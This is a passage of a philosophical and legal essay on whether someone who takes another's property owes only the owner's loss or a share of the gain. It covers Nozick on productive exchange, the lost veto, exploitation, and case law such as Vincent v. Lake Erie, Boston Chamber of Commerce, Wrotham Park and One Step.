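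Mack has since traced the problem to the word "harm". Nozick's principle of compensation covers acts that "might harm" others, where one would expect "might violate rights". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Mack calls it astonishing that almost nobody has noticed this, and says that the substitution allows Nozick to suppress blackmail as long as someone duly compensates the blackmailer. He refers to his fuller treatment, dated 2026, of implications that "should have discomforted Nozick". The choice of phrase makes no difference in the driver's case, since hitting a pedestrian both harms the pedestrian and crosses a boundary. But gossip can ruin a reputation without violating any right that Nozick recognises, and the reason that road users need not share their gains with the driver does not obviously apply to gossip.

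Rabinowitz gives two examples of how far the principle would reach. In the first, Jones threatens to open a second shop in a town with enough business for one, only so that the existing shopkeeper will pay him not to. In the second, Otto tells a racist neighbour that he will sell his house to a black family, only to get paid for not doing so. Under the principle, both exchanges are unproductive, so the shopkeeper may forbid the shop and the racist neighbour may forbid the sale. Rabinowitz suggests that Nozick could keep the principle but argue that people would agree not to enforce it, since enforcing it means judging other people's motives, and everyone has reason to fear that others will judge wrongly.

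These examples are strong evidence that unproductiveness alone does not justify a ban, but much weaker evidence about prices. One can reasonably think both that Jones is not entitled to a large share of the shopkeeper's profits for staying away and that the shopkeeper may not use force to keep Jones out. Nozick needs only the claim about prices to narrow his argument about dividing gains.

Other libertarians would not accept even that much. Nozick quotes the economist Murray Rothbard, who treated blackmail like any other transaction. Dominiak and Wysocki (2025) attribute this view to Rothbard and Walter Block, and criticise it in *Libertarianism and the Paradox of Blackmail*. In his own article, however, Wysocki also rejects Nozick's test. He argues that the productiveness of an exchange is "morally inert", and that libertarians should forbid only fraudulent exchanges. This would rule out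 blackmail when the blackmailer is bluffing, because the victim is deceived about what will happen if they don't pay, but not when the threat is sincere.

Wysocki also claims that some blackmail counts as productive on Nozick's own terms. If a blackmailer sincerely intends to talk unless the victim pays, he might reveal the secret if selling silence were banned, leaving the victim worse off than if the sale had been legal. But this assumes that the blackmailer would still intend to talk after the ban. Nozick asks us to imagine that everybody knows the sale is impossible, and a person who wanted only money would then have no reason to talk, or even to look for secrets.

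### Is selling a strip of land productive?

The owner of the strip did not make the land. Nozick does not apply his two conditions to this kind of seller in chapter 4, so any answer is an inference from his other cases, and he might have rejected it. Suppose the owner grazes sheep on the strip and the parties agree on a price of $400,000. If the owner had never existed, and nobody else had claimed the strip, the builder could have used it for free and would now be $400,000 richer. The absence condition therefore seems to hold. It would not hold for a carpenter who sells a table, because without the carpenter there would be no table.

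But it holds on only one of the two comparisons that Nozick treats as equivalent. He asks whether the buyer would be as well off if the seller "didn't exist at all or existed without having anything to do with" the buyer. For a blackmailer, both comparisons give the same answer. But if the owner exists, keeps the sheep behind a fence and never deals with the builder, the builder does not get the strip. Compared with that, the sale leaves the builder $600,000 better off. Nozick does not say whether keeping people off one's land counts as having something to do with them.

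Wysocki's refinement of the test would support the first comparison. He removes the seller, keeps everything else the same and lets nobody take the seller's place, which leaves the strip free for the builder. This is a natural way to treat a secret that only one person happened to discover, but less so for good building land, which somebody else would probably have claimed and also wanted to sell at a profit.

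The motive condition fails on either comparison. The strip is worth $100,000 to the owner apart from any sale, and the owner would still keep sheep on it if nobody could ever sell land. The sale is therefore not unproductive in Nozick's sense, even if the builder would have done better without the owner. The test may also not cover land sales at all. Rabinowitz's definition requires the buyer to be paying the seller not to do something, and the builder is paying for land. One could describe the builder as paying the owner to stop keeping others out, but almost any sale would fit that description.

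On page 86 Nozick asks what should happen when only the absence condition holds, which is the owner's position if we compare the sale with a world without the owner. He answers only for activities that risk crossing a boundary. Grazing sheep puts nobody's rights at risk, so the rule for the driver does not apply. The remaining precedents are the neighbour and the writer. If the owner is like the neighbour, the two sides negotiate the price, and the owner may keep the $400,000. If the owner is like the writer, the owner may charge only the $100,000 that giving up the strip would cost, and the builder keeps the whole surplus.

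The neighbour seems the better precedent. Nozick calls the neighbour's sale productive, and both cases concern what someone may do with their own land. But the builder can reply that unimproved ground, like a blackmailer's silence, gives the buyer only what they would have had without the seller. Whether that reply succeeds depends on whether the owner was entitled to shut others out in the first place, a question Nozick leaves to his Lockean proviso.

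A different owner might fence off an empty strip they have no use for, only because they have heard that the builder is coming. Both conditions may then hold. Under the rule for blackmailers, this owner may charge only what they give up by letting the builder have the land, which is $80,000 if others would pay that much for it and nothing if nobody else wants it. Wilkinson's earnings thesis, as summarised on the blog Surely Some Mistake? (2003), is stricter because it calculates the seller's minimum reward without considering other possible exchanges. It also covers every owner, including the one with the sheep, whereas Nozick limits only certain sellers to their costs.

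The motive condition also makes the price an owner may charge jump sharply. An owner who fences the strip purely to sell it, and has no other buyers, is entitled to no payment. An owner who gains $100 a year by keeping one sheep there has another motive for holding the land, and might negotiate for half a million dollars. A $100 annual benefit seems too small to justify such a large difference in what the builder owes.

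The test is also hard to apply if the owner has improved the land. Suppose the strip was a marsh that the builder could have used for a project worth $700,000, and the owner drained it, raising its value to the builder to $1,000,000. At a price of $250,000, the builder gains $750,000, which is more than the free marsh would have provided, so the absence condition fails. At $400,000, the builder gains only $600,000, and the condition holds. Nozick wants the test to determine when the parties may bargain over the gains, but here they would have to settle the price before they could apply it.

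## Is the power to refuse part of what the victim lost?

If the sale of the strip counts as a productive exchange, the owner may bargain for as much of the $900,000 as the builder will give up. That does not settle what the builder owes after paving the strip without asking. The owner has lost land that was worth $100,000 to them. The moral case for giving them a share of the gains is that they also lost the power to refuse, which was worth money.

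### The lost veto

In *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka (2005) divide full ownership into five kinds of right. An owner controls the use of the thing, can claim compensation from anyone who uses it without permission, can enforce these claims, can transfer the rights to others, and is immune from losing them without consent. The three add in a footnote that the rights of control, transfer and immunity imply a right to income, that is, to whatever the owner can get others to pay by selling or renting, consistent with those people's own rights.

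If the owner could have sold the strip for $400,000, a builder who takes it and pays $100,000 has paid for the land but not for the owner's permission, which would have cost another $300,000. On this argument, market compensation covers both things the builder took, while full compensation covers only the land.

An opponent may answer that full compensation already covers the loss of control, so far as the owner cares about it. The philosopher Gerald Gaus gives the reasoning in an essay in Chapman's (1991) *Compensatory Justice*. Another contributor, Loren Lomasky, holds that people value their particular projects rather than the level of welfare these produce, so compensation is always second best. Gaus replies that people trade one project against another all the time. An athlete, for example, might readily accept $100,000 for laboratory tests that impaired their performance for a month.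 If victims also value acting for themselves, the wrongdoer can usually pay for that loss too.

Suppose being bypassed bothers the owner so much that it would take another $20,000 to make up for it. Full compensation is then $120,000, however much the builder gains. An owner who values control for its own sake can therefore claim extra compensation, but not a share of the gains. To claim a share, the owner has to treat the veto as an asset whose value depends on what other people would pay.

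If the owner's claim is for a lost sale, the amount owed depends on whether the builder would have made an offer. A builder who hates negotiating and would have dropped the project rather than approach the owner owes only $100,000, while one who would have bought the strip owes $400,000. It would be strange to charge people less for being less willing to deal. The owner can avoid this result by claiming for the veto itself, which existed whatever the builder would have done. But then we can price the veto only by imagining a negotiation that would not have happened.

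Lomasky's reason to distrust imaginary negotiations is that only actual agreement can give permission. Even if you would gladly accept $10,000 to let me paint a moustache on your picture of Immanuel Kant, I may not put the money in your bank account and start painting. Lomasky is right about permission, but market compensation uses the imagined bargain only to set a price. A driver who wrecks a parked car may owe its market price even though the owner never agreed to sell it.

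One of Gaus's own examples raises a harder difficulty. You have told a colleague that you don't welcome visitors at night. She barges in anyway while you are tutoring a dreadful student, which ends the lesson, and you are delighted. Gaus thinks she wronged you by putting her decision in place of yours, but owes you no compensation because she did you no harm. If overriding the owner's choice is this kind of wrong, it may call for an apology or a punishment, but a payment of $300,000 is not the right remedy.

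But the owner of the strip can have two complaints. One is about disrespect, which money cannot remedy. The other is that the builder got something for free that the owner could have sold. This second complaint is about income, and Gaus accepts that much of our practical interest in property lies in its benefits, especially income.

Even so, the idea of ownership does not determine the amount of compensation. Vallentyne and colleagues conclude that full ownership is indeterminate on this point, because a stronger right to compensation for one person means a weaker immunity for another, who stands to lose more of their own property after crossing a boundary. By this reasoning, charging the builder $400,000 or $100,000 could be equally consistent with full ownership of the strip, so choosing between the two amounts requires some view of what rights are for.

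### Choices and interests

Vallentyne distinguishes rights that protect choices from rights that protect interests, which gives two such views. If the owner's right protects only interests, a builder who pays $100,000 while taking the strip leaves those interests as they were and, on the simplest version of this view, infringes no right. No one could then ask for more than restoration. If the right protects choices, the payment doesn't change the fact that the owner never consented.

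In Nozick's theory, rights protect choices, but on Vallentyne's reading his rule for repairing a violation is to compensate the victim for lost wellbeing. These positions are consistent because a payment can make up for a harm without making up for a wrong. That distinction also helps explain why full compensation can seem to leave something out.

Vallentyne objects that Nozick assumes, without argument, that rights protect choices. Infants and many animals have interests but cannot make autonomous choices, so only rights that protect interests could cover them. Suppose an infant has inherited the strip. The builder overrides no choice of the infant's, yet few people would think the builder owes less than if the owner were an adult. A guardian would have bargained, and the infant would be better off with $400,000 than with $100,000. So rights that protect interests fit restoration well only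 if we compare the owner's position with what it would have been if the builder had stayed away. Someone who thinks owners have a protected interest in profitable sales can use the same kind of right to defend giving the owner a share of the gains.

In his essay in Chapman's collection, Robert Goodin gives a reason for the narrower comparison. He thinks compensation exists to let people carry on with plans they have built on reasonable expectations. He denies that its purpose is to restore a just distribution, since courts award it to rich and poor alike and don't investigate how the victims acquired their property. Someone who sprays graffiti on Standard Oil's petrol pumps has to pay for the cleaning, however dubiously J. D. Rockefeller built the company.

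On Goodin's account, $100,000 seems enough for an owner who planned to keep grazing sheep and had never heard of the builder, because the owner's plans did not depend on a windfall. Goodin also excludes speculative gains. Governments guarantee bank deposits but not the value of shares, because people have no good grounds for expecting high business profits over the long run. An owner who had advertised the strip and had good reason to expect an offer of $400,000 would have a better case for more compensation.

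Owners might reply that they reasonably expect people to ask permission. Goodin allows that an expectation can be reasonable on moral grounds, so people may reasonably expect not to be victims of crime even where crime is common. But expecting others to ask is different from expecting a particular price. Elizabeth Anderson, who comments on Goodin in the same collection, makes a more promising objection. She thinks compensation serves to promote people's autonomy and meet their basic needs, as well as to protect plans they have already made. If so, a payment that leaves out the owner's lost choice may be too small even when the owner's plans were not disrupted.

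### Exploitation

A victim who has been restored can still have a complaint, because one person can treat another unfairly without leaving them worse off. The seller of the $1,000 bottle of water seems to treat the hiker lost in the desert this way. Similarly, the owner of the strip might accept that $100,000 made up for the loss but still object that the builder secured the whole gain by using the power to take the land.

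The argument needs a standard of fairness, though. For Alan Wertheimer, a fair price is roughly the one a competitive market would reach, because in such a market neither side can take special advantage of the other's position. By this standard, $1,000 for the bottle is unfair, but the standard doesn't clearly help the owner. Competition among similar owners would push the price towards $100,000, competition among builders would push it towards $1,000,000, and with only one owner and one builder there is no competition to set a price. So the argument from exploitation shows only that a payment of $100,000 could be unfair.

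The owner might even be the exploiter. Wilkinson quotes a passage in which John Locke describes a man who asks £40 at home for a horse that would fetch £20 at a market. One customer refuses. The next day another arrives who will lose a much more important piece of business without the horse, and the seller, knowing this, charges £50. Locke says that the seller robs the second customer of £10. The builder could similarly argue that the owner's permission is worth $300,000 only because the builder needs that particular piece of ground, and that the owner did nothing to create the need.

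This objection is too broad if it condemns every price that depends on how badly someone wants a thing, since nearly all prices do. Locke objects more narrowly to charging a buyer more than the seller would have asked of anybody else. He lets the seller ask £40, twice the market price, because the seller would have asked anybody for the same amount. By that standard, an owner who would have asked any buyer for $400,000 may ask the builder for it, but an owner who was asking $150,000 may not raise the price on hearing about the warehouse. Locke does not limit either owner to the least they would have accepted, which is all that full compensation provides.

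### Repairing the loss and leaving the gain

Defenders of restoration often appeal to corrective justice, the part of justice that sets things right between a wrongdoer and a victim. They say it is meant to repair losses, and that dividing new wealth is a separate matter. But Aristotle's classic statement of corrective justice also covers gains. In the passage Gaus quotes, the judge takes from the aggressor "any gain he may have secured". The legal philosopher Jules Coleman, whom Gaus and Lomasky both discuss, holds that wrongful gains and wrongful losses should both be annulled.

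When someone steals $100, returning the money annuls both the victim's loss and the thief's gain. When the builder pays $100,000 for the strip, the payment annuls the victim's loss but leaves the builder with a gain of $900,000. If that gain is wrongful, the builder may not keep it under corrective justice as Aristotle and Coleman understand it.

It doesn't follow that the owner should have the builder's gain. Coleman argues that the principle that identifies wrongful gains and losses does not determine how to eliminate them, and a fine would remove the builder's gain just as well as a payment to the owner. Gaus objects to separating who did the wrong from who pays, because the money for victims may then come from innocent people. This is a good objection to compensating victims with just anyone's money, but it has little force against a fine, which the builder pays.

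Another argument for restoration is that the builder created the gain by having the idea, raising the money and taking the risk, while the owner only held the land. But $1,000,000 is the most the builder would pay for the strip after allowing for every other cost of the project, including the builder's own time. The $900,000 that remains depends on the land as well as on the builder. If effort entitled the builder to all of it, a builder who bought the strip honestly for $400,000 could complain that $300,000 of his earnings had gone to the owner. The builder's effort may justify a larger share of the gain, but not all of it.

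Wilkinson's thesis that neither side has a title to the surplus rests on an account of earning. Working within Nozick's theory, he argues that people become entitled to things by earning them, and earn by giving something up. A worker gives up time and comfort, and a seller gives up the thing sold. The owner of the strip gives up something worth $100,000 and so earns $100,000. Wilkinson sees no reason why anyone should earn more than they give up.

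Wilkinson considers the objection that this would rob ordinary workers. Someone who shakes coconuts from trees might be willing to do the same work for half as many, and so would seem to have earned only half. He replies that such work has its own aim. Someone who sets out to build a hut would not be satisfied with half a hut, so the whole hut is the least that would have motivated the work. This reply is less convincing for coconuts, since half a pile is still worth having.

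Another objection is that people who own themselves are entitled to whatever flows from their talents and property. But if two people gain by dealing with each other, it is unclear whose self-ownership would suffer if they split the gain. Wilkinson answers that self-ownership does not require that somebody own everything, and that we would first have to show that the gain flows from what one of them owns. He leaves the question of who should get the surplus to other principles. His demand seems fair, but it applies to the builder as much as to the owner. If his argument defeats the owner's claim to $300,000, it also defeats the builder's claim to $900,000.

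Getting from there to restoration alone requires a rule that leaves unearned gains with whoever happens to have them. Under Gaus's "Liberal Principle", interfering with someone's activity requires justification. Taking the money from the builder is an interference, so the principle might support such a rule, but the builder got the money by interfering with the owner without justification. The rule is much more attractive when the crossing was justified, as it often is in an emergency.

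### The cabin and the dock

The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in an unexpected blizzard in the mountains. The hiker smashes a window to get into a stranger's locked cabin and shelters there for three days, eating the food and burning the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks the hiker is justified but infringes the owner's rights and owes compensation.

Suppose the window, food and furniture cost $800 to replace, and the hiker would have paid their life savings of $200,000 to survive. The surplus is $199,200. If the hiker owed the owner a third of the surplus on top of the damage, the bill would be $67,200. Hardly anyone would think the hiker owes that much.

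The Supreme Court of Minnesota considered a similar case in *R. C. Vincent and Another v. Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910). The steamship *Reynolds* finished unloading at a dock in Duluth at about ten o'clock on a November night in 1905. By then the wind was blowing at fifty miles an hour, and no tug could tow the ship away. The crew kept it tied up and replaced each rope that broke, while the waves threw the ship against the dock. The dock's owners claimed $1,200, and a jury put the damage at $500.

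The court agreed that the crew had acted prudently. If the ropes had parted without anyone's negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock, the shipowner would have owed nothing. But the crew had deliberately held the ship in place, saving it "at the expense of the dock". The court compared the shipowner to a starving man who may take food without guilt but must pay for it when he can. It upheld the award of $500. The dock's owners had sued only for the damage, so the court did not have to rule on whether they were owed a share of the ship's value. Still, a claim to a third of that value would seem outrageous.

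Some people think even $500 was too much. Judge Lewis dissented, arguing that the damage was an inevitable accident for which a careful ship's master was not at fault. The philosopher Philip Montague takes a similar view of the cabin, and finds it implausible that a blameless hiker should owe what a vandal would owe.

Lomasky replies that one of two innocent people has to bear the cost, and that the hiker incurred it to save his or her own life. If you need something that either you or someone else could provide, the burden of providing it falls on you. Gaus replies that a justified system of property would let people in dire and unexpected need use what belongs to others, as long as they pay. Payment then settles the hiker's debt, but a vandal has also shown the owner disrespect, which payment can't make up for. These are good reasons for the hiker to pay for the furniture, but they don't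 entitle the owner to a share of the value of the hiker's survival.

### Why a share seems excessive in a storm

Lack of time to bargain explains why the hiker may enter without asking, but not why the price should be low. If it were the only unusual thing about the case, market compensation would be the natural substitute for the missing bargain. Lomasky imagines that the hiker has a phone and can call the owner. Lomasky thinks that only a "moral monster" would refuse, and that the two would probably agree on a reasonable sum for room and board. If the owner demanded $67,200, we would be appalled, even though there was time to negotiate.

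The explanation could instead be that the owner has a duty to help. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, whom Lomasky quotes, imagines that the owner could press a switch that coats the furniture in fireproof foam. It would be wrong to press it. Lomasky adds a sign on the door forbidding entry even in a blizzard or a nuclear holocaust, and thinks the hiker may go in anyway. So in a blizzard the owner has no moral power to keep the hiker out, and therefore no veto to sell. The cabin is then not a counterexample to the lost-veto argument, because that argument implies that an owner without a veto has no claim to a share.

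The dock case is less straightforward, because the court spoke of the ship as property and did not mention the lives aboard. A duty to help a stranger save a ship is less obvious than a duty to help save a life. But the dock's owners needed only to leave the ropes alone, and they would lose little by doing so if the shipowner paid for the damage. Vermont's highest court had already held in 1908 that a dock owner was liable for the consequences when his representative untied a boat sheltering from a storm.

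A share may also seem excessive when the gain is only an avoided disaster, because the taker has to pay it out of what they already had. The hiker ends up no richer than before the storm, so a bill for $67,200 would leave the hiker much poorer. A builder who pays $400,000 for the strip, by contrast, is still $600,000 better off than before the project.

This seems right, but Nozick's account of productive exchange cannot explain why. The cabin's owner did not cause the storm, and the hiker is better off than if the owner and the cabin had never existed. Selling shelter is therefore productive in Nozick's sense, like guarding a shop against other people's violence.

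People escaping a disaster are not always entitled to pay only for the damage they do. Lomasky imagines a business, Rachel's Rescue Service, that runs mountain shelters, and private cabins may happen to stand next to them. A night at Rachel's costs about ten times as much as repairing a broken-into cabin. Lomasky thinks that a hiker who can afford the fee must pay it rather than use the cabin, even if the hiker would pay the cabin's owner triple damages and so leave the owner better off.

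Rachel's fee covers the cost of keeping the shelters ready and gives her an ordinary profit, and it doesn't depend on how much each hiker wants to live. In another version, she demands 80 per cent of a hiker's assets and future earnings, and Lomasky thinks it is then probably permissible for the hiker to break into the cabin. So a price seems excessive when it rises with how much the buyer stands to lose, as a third of the value of the hiker's survival does.

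Lomasky's thrill-seeking hiker has deliberately walked into forty-three blizzards, found an empty cabin each time, and always paid generously for the damage. Lomasky thinks the hiker wrongs the owners, because he could easily have avoided needing their cabins. He also had plenty of time to make arrangements. If he would have paid $5,000 for permission to use a cabin in bad weather, its owner could reasonably ask for part of that sum, even though he is escaping death like any other hiker by the time he breaks in.

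Some crossings avert no disaster. A photographer with ten minutes to catch a rare comet runs across the strip without asking, tramples $200 worth of plants, and sells the picture for $20,000. The owner had no duty to let the photographer in. Of the explanations for the low price in a storm, only the lack of time applies here, and that was never a good explanation of the price. A claim to part of the $20,000 may or may not succeed, but it isn't outrageous the way a claim to the hiker's savings is. The builder who paves the strip has an even weaker excuse, because the builder had months to ask. The cabin and dock cases therefore give little support to awarding restoration alone when the taker simply profits.

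Gaus suggests an explanation that might cover more cases. Everyone might agree to allow some takings if full compensation is paid, whether to meet dire need, to save on the cost of negotiating or to provide public goods. People have a reason to accept such a rule if they expect to be on both sides of it. The owner whose cabin shelters a stranger this winter may need a stranger's cabin next winter, and a landowner who lets a cable cross a field for only the cost of the disturbance gets cheaper electricity because others do the same. Each gives up a share of the gains on some occasions and keeps the whole gain on others. But this works only if the roles change often enough. If builders always take and sheep farmers never do, the farmers have no such reason to accept a rule that gives every gain to the builders.

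## Do courts award the owner's loss or a share of the taker's gain?

Courts may award either, depending partly on whether the law allowed the taking. A government that takes land for a road usually pays for what the owner lost. Someone who uses another person's land unlawfully may have to pay a reasonable price for the use even if the owner lost no money. Some courts go further and order disgorgement, which makes the wrongdoer hand over the profit.

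### What the owner lost

The US Supreme Court gave the best-known statement of the American rule for lawful takings in *Boston Chamber of Commerce v. City of Boston* (1910). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the question is "what has the owner lost, not what has the taker gained".

Boston laid out a street over 2,955 square feet of land that belonged to the Chamber of Commerce. A wharf company had a right to cross the land and to receive light and air over it, so the Chamber could not build there unless the company gave up that right. After the taking, the Chamber, the company and a bank that held a mortgage on the land together claimed $60,000, the land's full value if it had been unrestricted. The city replied that the Chamber had lost little, because it could hardly use the land anyway, and that the company had lost nothing, because a public street preserved its access, light and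 air. The two sides agreed that the damages would be $5,000 if the city was right, and the US Supreme Court ruled for the city.

The other $55,000 was value the owners could have created between them if the company had released its right, which it had not done. It was not a profit to the city. Like market compensation, the owners' claim therefore relied on a bargain that never took place, and Holmes called it a claim for "a loss of theoretical creation, suffered by no one in fact". He distinguished it from a request that the jury consider the chance of a release, to the extent that this chance raised the market value of the land.

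Holmes wrote his famous sentence in a dispute about divided ownership, not about the profits of a project, but later courts have used it as a general rule. In 2010 Connecticut's highest court quoted the US Supreme Court and added that the owner should be in as good a financial position as if the taking had not happened. This is close to full compensation as Nozick defined it. In practice, courts measure the loss by fair market value, which would leave the owner of the strip $20,000 short.

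The owner's present use of the land does not limit the award. If several housebuilders would pay $300,000 for the strip, the owner can claim that amount, even if the land is now used only for grazing sheep. But American and English courts generally leave out any value that the project itself creates. If a city plans a railway station and the news raises the price of every strip nearby from $80,000 to $500,000, the owner whose strip the city takes for the station gets $80,000.

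Without this exclusion, the public would have to pay extra for land because of its own spending on the station. That is a fair point about the city, but the owner across the road, whose land the city does not need, keeps a gain of $420,000 from the same project. An owner who gets only the earlier price is no worse off than if nobody had planned a station, but is much worse off than the neighbour.

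### Holdouts

The main argument for paying only for the loss is the danger of holdouts, owners who refuse a reasonable price to get more of the surplus. Suppose a railway needs ten strips in a row, each worth $100,000 to its owner, and the finished line would be worth $2,000,000 after all costs other than the land. The surplus is $1,000,000, so the railway could pay every owner well above their minimum. But each owner can block the line. If all ten insist on $250,000, the land costs $2,500,000 and nobody builds the railway.

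The last owner to sell has the most bargaining power. If the railway has spent $900,000 on nine strips that it cannot resell, it would pay up to $2,000,000 for the tenth rather than abandon the line. A railway that foresees this may not buy any strips.

The US Supreme Court's *Head v. Amoskeag Mfg. Co* (1885) concerned a similar problem with water mills. A dam that drives a mill backs up the river and may flood land upstream. Before there were special statutes, the owners of that land could sue repeatedly or have the dam removed. The court observed that a mill owner often could not use the river's power without the upstream owners' consent. Most American states therefore passed mill acts, which let the mill owner flood the land and pay for the damage.

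The court compared this to other cases in which people with connected property can block one another, such as when co-owners of a ship disagree about a voyage. The majority may send the ship to sea if they give the minority security for its safe return, or for the value of the minority's shares if it sinks. The minority then gets no part of the profits and no payment for the use of the ship. This rule restores what the objectors had without giving them a share of the gain, although it is easier to accept because they are secured against the loss of the ship.

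Holdouts are a good reason to take away the owners' veto, but a much weaker reason to deny them any of the surplus. A statute could let the railway take all ten strips but require it to pay each owner $40,000 on top of the owner's loss. Together the owners would receive $400,000 of the $1,000,000 surplus, and none could stop the line or get more by waiting.

The better objection to such a statute is that the surplus is often hard to measure. A court could estimate a railway's value from its ticket sales, but most roads and reservoirs bring in no revenue. A public road also benefits many people, probably including the land's former owner. Gaus's suggestion that people might accept a rule under which they sometimes lose a share and sometimes keep one therefore suits public roads, but it fits badly when a government takes a row of houses for a private company's factory. The gain then goes mostly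 to the company's shareholders, who are unlikely ever to give up their own homes on the same terms, and the company's accounts would help a court measure that gain.

### Statutes that pay more, or less

Some statutes require compensation greater than the owner's loss. New Hampshire's mill act of 1868, which the US Supreme Court printed with its opinion in *Head*, required courts to add 50 per cent to the damages. A mill owner could use the act only after a committee of three, or a jury if either side preferred, found that the mill needed the flooding and that the flooding was or might be of public benefit.

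A cotton manufacturer's dam had flooded Head's land on the Merrimack River. The US Supreme Court recorded that he was awarded $572.43 for the permanent right to flood it, including interest and the extra 50 per cent. The extra part was at most about $191, and the company had spent several million dollars on its works. The court upheld the act as a reasonable way to regulate the rights of people who own land along the same river. It gave no reason for the extra 50 per cent, which Head had no cause to challenge, as he was objecting to the taking itself.

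The Massachusetts mill act, as *Otis Company v. Ludlow Manufacturing Company* describes it, lacked this feature. The dam's owner paid only for harm actually done from time to time, on the theory that the owner gained no title to keep water on the land upstream.

The New Hampshire premium resembles a share of the gain, but it depends entirely on the loss. A mill owner who did $100 of damage would pay $150, whether he gained $1,000 or $1,000,000. The premium can also prevent a useful project. If flooding a field did $100 of damage and was worth $140 to the mill owner, he would not pay $150 for it, even though there was a surplus of $40. A rule that gave the landowner half of the surplus would cost the mill owner only $120, and the flooding would go ahead. The premium's advantage is that the court need not find out what the mill owner gains.

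India's land acquisition act of 2013 uses both methods. It adds a solatium, an extra payment for the compulsory nature of the taking, equal to the ordinary compensation. In rural areas it also multiplies the market value by a factor of up to two before adding the solatium. An owner whose land has a market value of $80,000 would therefore get $160,000 in a city and as much as $320,000 in the countryside. Both amounts exceed the $100,000 that would restore the owner of the strip, but, like New Hampshire's premium, neither depends on the taker's gain.

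Another section of the Indian act does give owners a share of the gain. If the new owner sells the land undeveloped within five years, the former owners or their heirs are entitled to 40 per cent of the increase in its value. If the land has risen in value by $500,000, they share $200,000. The section applies only to the first sale. It addresses Nozick's complaint about middlemen who take a thing only to pass it on. But the builder who puts a warehouse on the strip and keeps it would owe nothing under this section, however profitable the warehouse became.

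English law has recently moved in the other direction. Farmland near a town often sells for more than its value as farmland because buyers hope that the authorities will let them build on it. Owners normally receive this extra amount, called hope value, when a public body takes their land. The Levelling-up and Regeneration Act 2023 allows compensation without hope value for certain projects, including affordable housing, schools and hospitals, if the minister or other authority confirming the purchase decides that the public interest justifies it. The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 extends this power to some purchases on behalf of parish and town councils for affordable housing. If the buyer does not carry out the project, the former owner may be able to claim the hope value later.

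Suppose a field is worth £20,000 as pasture but would sell for £200,000 because it might get planning permission. If a public body takes the field and pays £20,000, the owner is £180,000 worse off than if it had not taken the field, and so is not fully compensated. Supporters of paying only the pasture value can reply that the £180,000 depends on a public decision to allow building, and that the owner did nothing to earn it. That may be a good argument about who should benefit from planning decisions, but it does not show that the owner has lost only £20,000.

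### A price for wrongful use

In a patent case of 1914, the Scottish judge Lord Shaw used an example to show that restoring the owner's position is not always enough. Someone takes an idle horse from a man who keeps horses for hire, rides it without asking, and returns it unharmed, saying that the horse "is the better for the exercise". Lord Shaw distinguished a principle of "restoration" from a principle of "price or hire", under which the rider has to pay for the ride.

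Lord Shaw needed the distinction because some of the infringing machines were sold in a territory where the patent's owners could not have traded. The infringers had to pay even though the owners had lost no sales there and the infringers would have sold the machines without the patented part.

The UK Supreme Court's *Morris-Garner and another v One Step (Support) Ltd* (2018) reviews this case and many like it. In an 1896 case, a company that tipped waste on somebody else's land had to pay both the loss in the land's value and a reasonable rent for the tipping. This agrees with Nozick's remark that dumping grounds have a price like any other resource.

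A reasonable hire need not include a share of the rider's gain. If the rider used the horse to reach a meeting and made £10,000 there, the hire would still be what stables usually charge, because competition between them keeps the price near the cost of providing a horse. The taker's gain matters much more when only one person can give permission, as in *Wrotham Park Estate Co Ltd v Parkside Homes Ltd* (1974).

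The owners of an English estate had sold some land on condition that nobody would build on it except to plans they approved. Developers later bought a part that was supposed to stay open and built fourteen houses on it without approval. The estate's owners sued, but people had moved in by the time of the judgment, and the judge, Brightman, would not order their homes demolished. The houses had not reduced the estate's value, so damages for the loss in value would have been nothing or a token sum, and Brightman doubted that this would be fair.

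Brightman awarded what the estate's owners might reasonably have demanded for relaxing the condition, although he accepted that they would never have agreed to relax it. He heard evidence that landowners who stood in the way of a development commonly asked for a half or a third of its value, but he settled on 5 per cent of the developers' expected profit. He noted that the estate's owners had known the land was on sale for housing and had said nothing, and that the developers had already paid a housing price for it.

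That price is a reason not to treat 5 per cent as the estate's share of the whole surplus. Lifting the condition made the land more valuable, and the person who sold it to the developers had already received much of that increase, so the developers' profit was only what remained. An imagined bargain can also be far from a real one. Here the owners would have refused any offer, so Brightman replaced them with reasonable people who would sell.

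Later judges insisted that the award was meant to compensate the owners, not to strip the developers of their profit. On this view, the profit mattered only because it affected how much the developers would have paid for permission. As in the lost-veto argument, the owners had lost the chance to charge for something they had a right to refuse.

### Where the imagined bargain stops

*One Step* limited awards of this kind. In 2006 a woman received £3.15 million for selling her half of a company that supported young people leaving care. She and a colleague promised not to compete with it for three years. They set up a rival business that was trading in the same areas by August 2007, and sold it in 2010 for £12.8 million.

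One accountant estimated that the competition had cost the company between £3.4 million and £4.6 million. Another estimated a reasonable price for releasing the pair from their promises at between £5.6 million and £6.3 million. The lower courts allowed the company to claim the price of a release, partly because its loss was hard to prove and the breach was deliberate. The UK Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back for a judge to assess the company's actual loss.

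Lord Reed, writing for the majority, held that an imagined price measures the loss only if the broken promise protected a valuable asset, such as control over land, a patent or confidential information. If someone uses the asset without permission, its owner loses the value of the right to control that use. In his view, a promise not to compete is different because it protects the company's profits, and a court can estimate lost profits directly. He also denied that damages for breach of contract should depend on whether the breach was deliberate.

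Lord Reed did not think the price of a hypothetical bargain was easier to calculate than an ordinary loss. Judges used to choose a rough figure, as Brightman did, but accountants now model the negotiation in elaborate detail. The method also fails if no reasonable person in the owner's position would have sold at any price. Nozick's doubts about finding a market price after the event seem well justified.

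The distinction between assets and other promises is less clear than Lord Reed's conclusion suggests. The company could have sold a release from the promise not to compete, just as a landowner can sell permission to build. If the landowner suffers a loss when deprived of the chance to charge for permission, it is unclear why the company does not. Lord Reed answers that contract law secures the results of performance, not the value of the contract as something to trade. This explains the legal rule, but someone who does not already hold that view of contracts could reasonably ask for further justification.

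### The cave under the neighbour's land

In *Edwards v. Lee's Administrator* (1936), the Kentucky Court of Appeals awarded part of the trespasser's profit. L. P. Edwards found a cave whose entrance was on his family's land. He named it the Great Onyx Cave, widened the paths, advertised it along the roads and built a hotel for visitors. Part of the cave ran under the land of a neighbour, F. P. Lee, who sued in 1928.

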